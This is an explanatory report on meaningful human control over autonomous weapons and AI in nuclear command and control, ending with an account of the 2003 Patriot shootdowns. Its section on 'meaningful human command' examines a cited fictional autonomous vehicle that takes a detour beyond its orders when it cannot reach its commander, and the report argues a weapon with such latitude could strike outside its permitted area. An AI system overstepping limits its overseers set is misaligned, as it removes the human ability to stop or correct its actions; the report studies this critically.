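# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and the case for a stricter standard in nuclear systems

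## Autonomous weapons, nuclear warning and the forms of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The usual term in United Nations texts is "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. For more than a decade governments have argued over whether to ban or restrict such weapons, mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of the argument concerns the phrase "meaningful human control". Definitions differ, but the core idea is that people must have adequate information, time, authority and responsibility to control the use of force, and that formal approval alone is not enough. Someone who clicks "approve" on a target he knows nothing about has authorised the strike but not necessarily controlled it.

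The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by all five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that humans will keep control over nuclear weapons, so hardly anyone openly defends a machine that launches missiles on its own. The harder question concerns the satellites, radars, analysts and software that produce the warning on which a president would act, because a human can control the launch decision and still have only wrong information to base it on.

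### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to stop a column of armoured vehicles coming down a road. A sensor picks up the column (detection). A person or software then works out that the vehicles are enemy armour and not grain lorries (identification), and chooses which one to hit and when (selection). Someone with authority permits the attack (approval), and the weapon fires (strike). Real operations blur and repeat these steps, but the list is good enough to show at which steps the machines differ.

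With a remotely piloted drone, people do nearly all the work of finding and attacking a target. The crew watches the video, recognises the vehicles, picks one, gets permission from a commander and fires. Although nobody is aboard, such a drone may leave every decision about targets and force to its operator, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in a November 2026 explainer.

A decision-support system is software that gives a person warnings, assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Here it would sift drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, mark the vehicles as hostile and put them near the top of a target list, which an officer then approves or rejects. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), describes a possible nuclear version.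 Software ranks targets by threat, strategic importance and position and reorders the list as intelligence comes in, and targeting officers review the changes before anyone acts on them. The officer gives the approval, but the software has detected and identified the targets and done most of the selection before she looks at the screen, so the value of her approval depends on what she can check for herself and how long she has to check it.

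With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes earlier. Someone activates the weapon, perhaps limiting it to one stretch of road for a few hours. It then searches for targets, selects them and fires by matching sensor readings against target characteristics that people set beforehand. Nobody approves the individual attacks, and the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will hit, or when or where. An autonomous weapon does not need AI (one that fires on anything with a certain fixed signature would qualify), though AI can make its behaviour harder to predict or explain.

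Military writers call this sequence a loop and sort weapons by the human's place in it. With a human in the loop, a person must authorise each engagement. The US Department of Defense's 2012 wording, quoted by the Arms Control Association, requires a human operator's "selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human on the loop can stop the system's engagements, but the system can begin them without her approval. A human out of the loop has no part in engagements after the system is activated. These terms classify weapons by who may act, not by how much that person knows or how long she has to decide. A supervisor is on the loop whether she has two seconds to veto an attack or twenty minutes and a clear video feed.

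It also leaves out automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. An officer shows this bias if she sees children climbing out of a "hostile vehicle" but approves the strike anyway because the software has been right all week. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects the danger to be greatest in a crisis, when time is short, the information is ambiguous and the stress is extreme. He is writing about nuclear operations, but the same mechanism applies in the case of the armoured column.

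International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever machine is used. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and their property, so a crew may fire at a tank but not at the farmer's tractor behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, so an army may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, so if a bus will be off a bridge in a minute and waiting has no drawback, they must wait.

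A drone crew can weigh these things for the column it is watching, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to weigh them in advance, for targets and surroundings she has not seen. This is roughly why the International Committee of the Red Cross, as Anews reports, warns that weapons whose effects people struggle to predict and limit also make it harder to comply with the law.

### From a rocket plume to a launch order

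Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that its purpose is to let the president make nuclear decisions that are "both informed and executable". The American system has over 250 components, added piecemeal from the 1950s on, starting with a line of Arctic radars to detect Soviet bombers. The system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never go off by accident or without that order, and these two demands are in tension.

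Other nuclear-armed states organize control differently (India and Pakistan, for instance, put councils in charge), but the American chain is well documented, and it also runs from detection to strike.

Early warning refers to the satellites, radars and analysis that detect a missile attack and report it to decision-makers. A large missile gives off intense heat as it climbs, and infrared sensors on American early-warning satellites detect that heat almost at once.

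**The warning centre.** Ground stations immediately send the data to three places: NORAD in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives this account, drawing partly on interviews with former nuclear officials.

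Duty teams first tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. Radars at five ground sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can then detect intercontinental missiles in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles started. Specialists call the comparison of satellite and radar data dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack through what the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as "two independent information sources using different physical principles". This helps because there is no particular reason why something that fools a satellite's heat sensor would also fool a radar at the same moment.

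Accounts differ on how firm a rule dual phenomenology is. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle describes a looser system, in which the president could hear of a possible attack within minutes of launch and order a nuclear strike before ground radars had added any information. These accounts may describe different moments, the formal alert and the president's freedom to act. If so, dual phenomenology governs how the military assesses an attack but does not bind the president. Radar can confirm that missiles are flying, but neither kind of sensor can establish whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Using two sensors also protects much better against a fault in one of them than against a later error, when software merges both data streams into a single assessment.

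Increasingly senior officials join a secure call, and they bring in the president if the warning holds up or looks like a massive surprise attack. The commander of Strategic Command would probably brief him on the prepared strike options, which are carried with the president in the briefcase known as the football. If the discussion turns to using nuclear weapons, the call becomes a formal decision conference. Some advisers may be unreachable, and the president may ignore those on the call, since he alone has the authority to order a launch and needs nobody's agreement.

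To order a nuclear strike, the president proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. The Pentagon centre then turns his choice into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which it could transmit within a minute.

Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-officer crews, and any two of those crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys. The missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen. Nobody can disarm or recall either kind of missile in flight. Knight-Boyle adds that the crews would have practically no idea why the order came. They can check that the order is authentic but not the warning behind it, so any control that rests on information has to happen earlier, in the warning centres and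 the conference.

### The time limits, and launch under attack

Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. To retaliate before the warheads land, the country would have to complete every step from detection to launch in that time. In the 30-minute case, using Knight-Boyle's figures, a president who waits for radar at minute ten and leaves three minutes for sending the order and firing the land-based missiles has at most about seventeen minutes, which must also cover the assessment, reaching advisers and the briefing. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. In a passage of his memoirs that Knight-Boyle quotes, Ronald Reagan gave the figure as six minutes.

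The time pressure comes from an option called launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Many writers use "launch on warning" to mean much the same thing. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target, and launching them early keeps them from being destroyed there. During the Cold War, American planners held that the Soviet Union would be deterred from a massive surprise attack only if it knew that the United States could still retaliate, and a prompt launch was one way to guarantee that.

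Critics reply that the same hurry could start a war by accident. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and a president who had acted on one within half an hour would have set off a nuclear exchange. Defenders of the option, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, answer that the president does not have to use it and can wait for better information. They add that bombers can take off early, submarines at sea would probably survive, and a president would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack if there were no crisis already under way. It is fair to say that the president may wait, but this is less reassuring in a crisis, when he would feel pressed to act before the land-based missiles could be destroyed.

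Software already does part of the work in this chain. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that merge sensor feeds and characterise the threat, programs that set out options and their consequences for leaders, and tools that compose the launch message once a human has decided. None of these decides whether to launch. It is less clear how far modern AI has entered NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is already under way, citing among other evidence General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who described AI as "central" to modernising NC3 but insisted that human judgement would stay final. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. These assessments may differ partly because they draw the boundary of NC3 in different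 places. Much of NC3 is secret, and most of its systems also serve conventional missions.

### Two claims about control

One claim in these debates is that weapons need meaningful human control, which means that whoever uses force must be able to understand its use, decide on it and stop it. A signature at the end of an automated process is not enough. The other claim is that AI that informs or executes nuclear decisions must meet requirements beyond those for other military AI, even where a human formally makes the decision. This report calls that position a stricter nuclear standard, though it takes different forms.

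Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their agreement does not cover the inputs to that decision, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has acted on the agreement since.

Supporters of the stricter standard give three main reasons. First, the harm would be irreversible and far greater than that of any battlefield error, because one mistaken launch could start a nuclear war. Second, leaders may have only minutes to decide, which Shanahan warns is too little time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation, and they may not even know that AI was involved. He grants that in other scenarios they could have days or weeks. Third, warning tools can hardly be tested on real cases, because no country has ever come under attack from nuclear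 missiles. Shanahan also holds that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but not sufficient.

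## Article 36's proposal and the rival definitions of meaningful control

"Meaningful human control" entered the debate as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from his ministry had said that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors without asking anyone, and that this would be legal if the controlling system could properly apply the law of armed conflict. Both statements can be true only if "human control" means very little. The following month Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, published *Killer Robots* (2013), which asked the government to commit to the firmer standard of "meaningful human control over individual attacks".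 Article 36 also helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

An example makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a commander wants to clear a path for aircraft through enemy air defences. She launches a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. For two hours it searches a square ten kilometres on each side for radar pulses, compares any it detects with a stored library of enemy signals, and dives on the first match without anyone's approval. Intelligence officers believe there are two lorry-mounted radars in the square, which also contains a town with a hospital.

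*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), listed the Israeli Harpy as a deployed munition that works without human approval of specific targets.

### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36 set out three requirements for each individual attack. The operator and the planners need to know what is in the target area, why a specific object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, so failing to press a veto button in time would not count. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

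The commander can meet some of these requirements before launch. She knows the mission's purpose and what the warhead does, and she has a map. But she cannot know why the munition will select a particular object, because it has not selected one yet. Launching it is a positive action, but whether that starts the attack depends on how an attack is defined. She started the attack if it includes the whole two-hour flight, but nobody started it if it is only the munition's dive, after an hour and forty minutes, on a lorry parked outside the hospital.

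Article 36 leaned towards the narrower reading. It accepted that one attack may involve several target objects, but held that human control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. It also said that a human who only sets a mission's parameters does not have enough control.

Article 36's proposal did not condemn every weapon that fires by itself. Ship-mounted guns already shot down incoming missiles automatically, and their defenders argued that the operator understood the sensor and could restrict where and for how long it ran. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight such restrictions had to be. The commander could therefore come closer to meeting the standard by limiting the mission's area and duration. If she sends the munition for ten minutes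 over a hilltop where video has just shown her a radar, she leaves very little to the machine. A two-hour mission over a hundred square kilometres would probably fail the standard, although Article 36 gave no figures either.

### Where one attack ends

Three years later Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, developed the idea in more detail for diplomats at a CCW meeting. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts her, with no real awareness of the situation, is not in control.

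Roff and Moyes then list what strengthens control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to find out why it did something. The user needs accurate information about the result she wants, how the weapon works and where it will operate. Someone must start the process while that information is still accurate, and people must be able to intervene in time. Afterwards, identifiable people must answer for what happened. Much of this depends on engineers, trainers and buyers long before any war starts, so Roff and Moyes want control built in before, during and after the fighting.

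For the radar mission this means, at a minimum, a way to call the munition off and a design that fails safely, perhaps by ditching in an empty field if it loses its navigation signal. The commander also needs recent information, because photographs taken in the morning may be useless by noon if the radars are on lorries. Roff and Moyes point out that the result becomes harder for a commander to predict as the area grows, the time lengthens and the surroundings get more complicated. They name no cut-off and regard the choice of one as political. They also let "another system" intervene when the weapon is too fast for people, which is hard to reconcile with calling the control "human".

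Roff and Moyes are firmer about who has to decide. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the tactical level. On their reading, a general who approves a month-long campaign against air defences does not thereby control each strike in it, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human order.

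Roff and Moyes admit, however, that nobody has settled where one attack ends. Suppose the commander launches six munitions and they destroy six radars scattered across the square. An army that favors autonomous weapons has an incentive to call this one attack, since it then needs only one order and one legal judgement. Roff and Moyes want a requirement for human control so that armies can't stretch the term "attack" in this way. But the requirement applies to attacks, so it can prevent this only if states also agree on roughly how large an attack may be.

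### Control as soldiers already exercise it

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) started instead from how people use weapons now. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they found three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, developers have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

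None of these components expressly requires a person to approve each target or to be able to stop the weapon in flight. The omission is probably deliberate, and it fits their reasoning. In an article for Just Security, an online law and security forum, the two argued that a definition must have missed what is new about autonomy if it rules out many weapons that have been used without controversy for decades.

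On this account the commander's launch counts as a conscious decision, but whether she knows enough to ensure that the strike is lawful depends on what is in the square. She may well know enough if it covers empty desert, where a radar is almost certainly military and nobody lives nearby. If there is a town in the square, she would have to know roughly what will be next to those lorries for the next two hours, and it is hard to see how she could. The developers would also need to have tested the munition in realistic conditions, which presumably include airport and weather radars.

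The appeal to existing practice is weaker for the Harpy than for a ship's missile defences. UNIDIR, citing Scharre himself, noted that few countries had chosen to deploy such weapons even though the technology was fairly accessible. Governments may have had various reasons for this, but such limited adoption does not show decades of general acceptance. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), CNAS presented the same components to governments as a description of present practice and took no position on whether they should adopt the concept.

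### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology asked the more basic question of what it is to control something at all. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that the two philosophers built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A woman who goes to a party but would have stayed at home if her child had been ill acts from such a process, while a sleepwalker does not.

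Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from single people to people and machines working together. Under their tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that a strong reason against an attack prevents it. Under their tracing condition, the system's behaviour must lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

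Tracking depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the munition finds a radar in an open field and destroys it, as the commander wanted. If the radar crew had parked beside the hospital, the munition would still have dived, because it can detect radar pulses but not patients. The mission therefore fails the tracking condition even when nothing goes wrong. The commander could improve tracking without adding an approval button, for instance by programming a no-strike zone around the hospital or by choosing a square with no civilians in it.

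Tracing can fail separately, because it requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. An engineer may know that the munition sometimes mistakes a weather radar for a military one but not know where the army is using it, while the commander accepts responsibility for the weapon but believes it never errs.

These conditions explain why a click on "approve" can be worthless. If an officer approves whatever appears on her screen, adding her to the process does not make it any more responsive to reasons. The conditions also imply, awkwardly for Article 36, that a well-designed weapon with no approval step could be under better control than a badly designed one with an approval step. But it is difficult to say when a weapon meets them, because nobody can list in advance every reason that ought to stop an attack. Liu and Xu describe meaningful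 human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on.

### Different weapons, different levels of control

Two Italian scholars, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, think no single level of human control suits every weapon. They reject the Dutch government's position that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage, because it places no limits on what a weapon does after launch. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, because it would prohibit Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and which few people oppose for being autonomous.

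What should stay constant, in their view, is the purpose of having a human there. She should catch mistakes that the machine would miss, be someone whom a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes varies. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
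3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that humans set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The required level depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and any looser level needs an exception that states have agreed on internationally. States might accept level 4 for a purely defensive system that targets missiles, not people, and level 3 in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Features that make a weapon less predictable, including loitering, learning and swarming, call for stricter control, closer to levels 1 and 2.

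The radar munition is at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful control unless the area and time are so narrow that a human effectively chooses the target. A mission of two hours over a hundred square kilometres is too broad to meet that condition. They worry in particular about a newer Harpy that can search for up to nine hours, during which civilians may appear or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Under their default rule, the commander would need a live link so that a human could choose the target.

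They also cite Britain's Brimstone missile as an example of a military having similar doubts. The missile could originally search for and hit targets by itself within an area its operator had set. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human pick the target with a laser.

If the town is in the square, the munition is hard to justify on any of these accounts. They differ mainly over the desert. Horowitz and Scharre could allow the mission there, and so could Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven if the planners have made sure the area is empty. For Article 36 and for Roff and Moyes, the answer depends on whether the whole flight counts as one attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a human to choose the target or, if states had agreed to an exception, at least to approve it.

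### Is the phrase too vague, or redundant?

CNAS reported that some countries at the 2015 CCW meeting called meaningful human control a vague and unhelpful concept. UNIDIR had already observed that "meaningful" is inherently subjective and that people were using the phrase without saying whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not much more precise.

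Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" marks a gap that states have to fill by negotiation. UNIDIR adds that humanitarian law already relies on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that its treaties do not define. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a full definition before talks can begin, but it helps the commander less. Two lawyers who both accept the principle could still disagree about what an attack is, and therefore about whether she may launch over the desert.

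Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, makes a different complaint in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, taking Article 36's elements one at a time. She argues that the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to gather information, so that element adds nothing. Requiring a positive human action would add something, but it would cancel much of the advantage of autonomy, which is to hand slow and error-prone human decisions to a machine. Accountability matters, but it comes after the attack and does not change how the weapon behaves. She also notes that the law does not expressly require human control, only that weapons and the ways armies use them comply with existing obligations.

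Article 36 agreed with that last point in 2013 but drew the opposite conclusion. If a defence ministry can read existing law as permitting a drone to fire based on its own sensor data, there is a case for a new rule that forbids this. Trabucco's criticism of the positive action also implies that the proposal as a whole is not redundant, because a rule that slows armies down must forbid something they could otherwise do. On accountability, Roff and Moyes would answer that people who expect to face consequences act differently beforehand. This seems right about the commander, though Trabucco is correct that accountability has no effect on the munition once it is in the air.

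Trabucco herself suggests looking at the weapon's whole life. She imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle fifteen seconds away from a residential area and asks permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco asks what the designers decided about such cases, and why a campaign planner authorised the drone to strike in that area at all. These are good questions that an inquiry into the operator alone would miss. Roff and Moyes also want control in design and planning, but they would not accept it as a substitute for human judgement about the particular attack. Trabucco does not say how much control at each stage would be enough.

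### Is control over AI an illusion?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can exercise meaningful control over AI weapons at all. She argues that the technology works at speeds and in ways that human thinking cannot match, and that it shapes how its operators see the situation.

Suppose the army does add a live link, and an operator has ten seconds to approve each dive. Her screen shows a grey rooftop, a bright dot and the words "enemy radar, 95 per cent". Trabucco, who does not oppose autonomy, points out that she might respond differently if the screen emphasised the 5 per cent chance of error. Between alerts she may have stared at an empty map for an hour and a half, and people are bad at staying vigilant when nothing happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override what the machine has already decided. Much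 of this would apply equally to software that only recommends targets.

Defenders of human control can answer part of the objection with better design. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to receive information they can understand, including the reasons for a proposed target, and training in how the weapon tends to fail. The army can also give operators more time or fewer munitions to watch. But no interface will help if the mission works only at machine speed. In that case, Schwarz's argument is a reason not to use the weapon, or to use it only where nobody needs to make a last-second judgement, rather than a reason to drop the requirement for human control.

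### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, has proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People may be poor at supervising weapons in combat, so they would instead establish beforehand, through rigorous testing, that a weapon can do its job, and take responsibility for that finding.

This approach keeps the parts of control that engineers can measure. They can find out on a test range how often the munition mistakes an airport radar for a military one, and a named official can certify that the rate is low enough. But it gives up human judgement at the time of the attack, and no test can predict what will be near a particular radar then.

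Article 36 made a related point against the British doctrine note. The note expected testing and certification to be slow and very expensive, but it treated proportionality as a problem that some form of artificial intelligence might eventually solve. Article 36 argued that a person has to make a moral judgement about proportionality and answer for it, because there is no correct formula for weighing the destruction of a radar against harm to the patients next door.

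A supporter of certification could point out that conditions on the certificate, such as use only at sea or only in empty desert, would remove many of the worst cases. But somebody would still have to check that the desert is empty on the day of use, so control would still depend on the commander and the information she has.

### Command instead of control

*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. It is modelled on the advance care directive, which patients write to tell doctors what to do if they later become unable to decide for themselves. Commanders would first get to know the system through trials, exercises and simulations, which would slow down its rapid decisions or speed up its long missions so that a human could follow them. They would then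 consult experts and write down which actions they authorise. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

Writing a directive in advance gives the commander valuable time to think, which she will not have once the munition finds a radar, and leaves a record of who authorised what. But it also makes her much less able to change her mind when the facts change. The medical comparison is imperfect too, because a patient consents to what happens to her own body, while a directive can affect people living near the radar who never consented. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this, and her method does not set the legal limits that each directive would need.

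In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a looser arrangement under almost the same name. They base it on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why but letting them decide how. A human commander would state her intent and set limits, and the machine would choose its own actions within them. They argue that constant supervision needs a communication link that an enemy can jam, and that it sacrifices the speed armies want from autonomy. They also note that the expert group in Geneva has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

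Their approach keeps a responsible commander, explicit limits and prior testing, but gives up close oversight of each action. Their fictional example suggests that it may give up more. An unmanned ground vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, its orders are to notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when it is already under way, and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative expected of a good human subordinate.

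That is probably right for an ambulance, since waiting might have killed the patient. But the radar munition might detect a radar 700 metres outside its square, 7 per cent of the square's width, while the enemy is jamming the link. With the same latitude, it would attack, and the commander would learn about the strike too late to stop it. Hepworth and colleagues do want legal and ethical guardrails on what machines may do. For a weapon, some of those would have to be limits that it cannot relax when it loses contact, even if that means not attacking a real radar.

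## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

People object least to autonomy in missile defence, because an incoming missile leaves little time for thought and shooting one down normally harms nobody. The US Army's Patriot system seems to fit the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest for missile defences. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It also shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three men aboard.

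### How a battery classifies what it detects

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at screens. When the radar picks up an object, the computer joins successive echoes into a "track" and compares its speed, height and direction with stored criteria for different kinds of threat. The battery can also send an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If the object moves like a missile and does not answer, the computer may classify it as one.

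The soldiers see only a symbol for that classification. Their job is to add information the computer lacks, such as news from battalion headquarters that friendly aircraft are returning.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a soldier authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless a soldier stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

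Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode gives the crew few points at which they can influence an engagement. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and ambiguous tracks are much more common.

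The Army initially instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because they could not handle each engagement manually in time. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war and increasingly relied on automatic mode.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was following the published speed and height for its route, and the pilot had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They queried the track, received no answer and fired. The interceptor instantly killed both airmen,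 whom the RAF names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, describes the many things that went wrong. Ground crew had checked that the Tornado's encrypted IFF worked before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The aircrew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

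The battery also had problems. It lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. A complete power failure would presumably have prevented a reply to that query too, but the board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. Its computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them.

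The board put the crew's decision time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the board is probably the better source. It had the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The difference matters because the board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

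### The F/A-18

Commanders wanted a second check before the batteries fired at anything else. According to Hawley, they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. The system could then classify a track and prepare to engage it, but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared near Karbala in central Iraq. The tactical director, the officer at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare, but the computers were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

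US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command post ordered two launches.

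Hawley says the computer displayed a missile where there was nothing, whereas Central Command says the soldiers misidentified a real aircraft. A known fault may connect the two accounts. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says neighboring Patriot radars could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both batteries. Dual phenomenology is meant to avoid this problem in nuclear warning.

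Neither Hawley nor The Washington Post gives the state of the jet's IFF or how many seconds were available. IFF might not have helped much, since a phantom missile has no transponder and the lack of a reply would have looked normal.

### Why supervisors lose the skill to intervene

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had given the crews a job people are bad at.

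An operator who runs an engagement by hand follows the tracks, queries the doubtful ones and decides what each is, and so builds up a picture of the sky. If the computer does this work, she watches indicators instead, and her attention drifts when nothing happens for hours. She then notices faults later, and takes longer to correct them because she has to rebuild the picture before she can judge whether to step in.

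The operator's skill also fades over months and years. The computer handles the routine tracks that would have given her practice and leaves her the ambiguous ones, so her daily work does little to prepare her for the hardest cases. After a long run of correct classifications, she comes to see checking as a waste of time. Simulators help, but Hawley points out that it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would have to intervene.

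These problems were known before 2003. Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) in 1992, while trying to dissuade the Army from relying on automatic mode. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the 1992 version had "predicted everything that happened".

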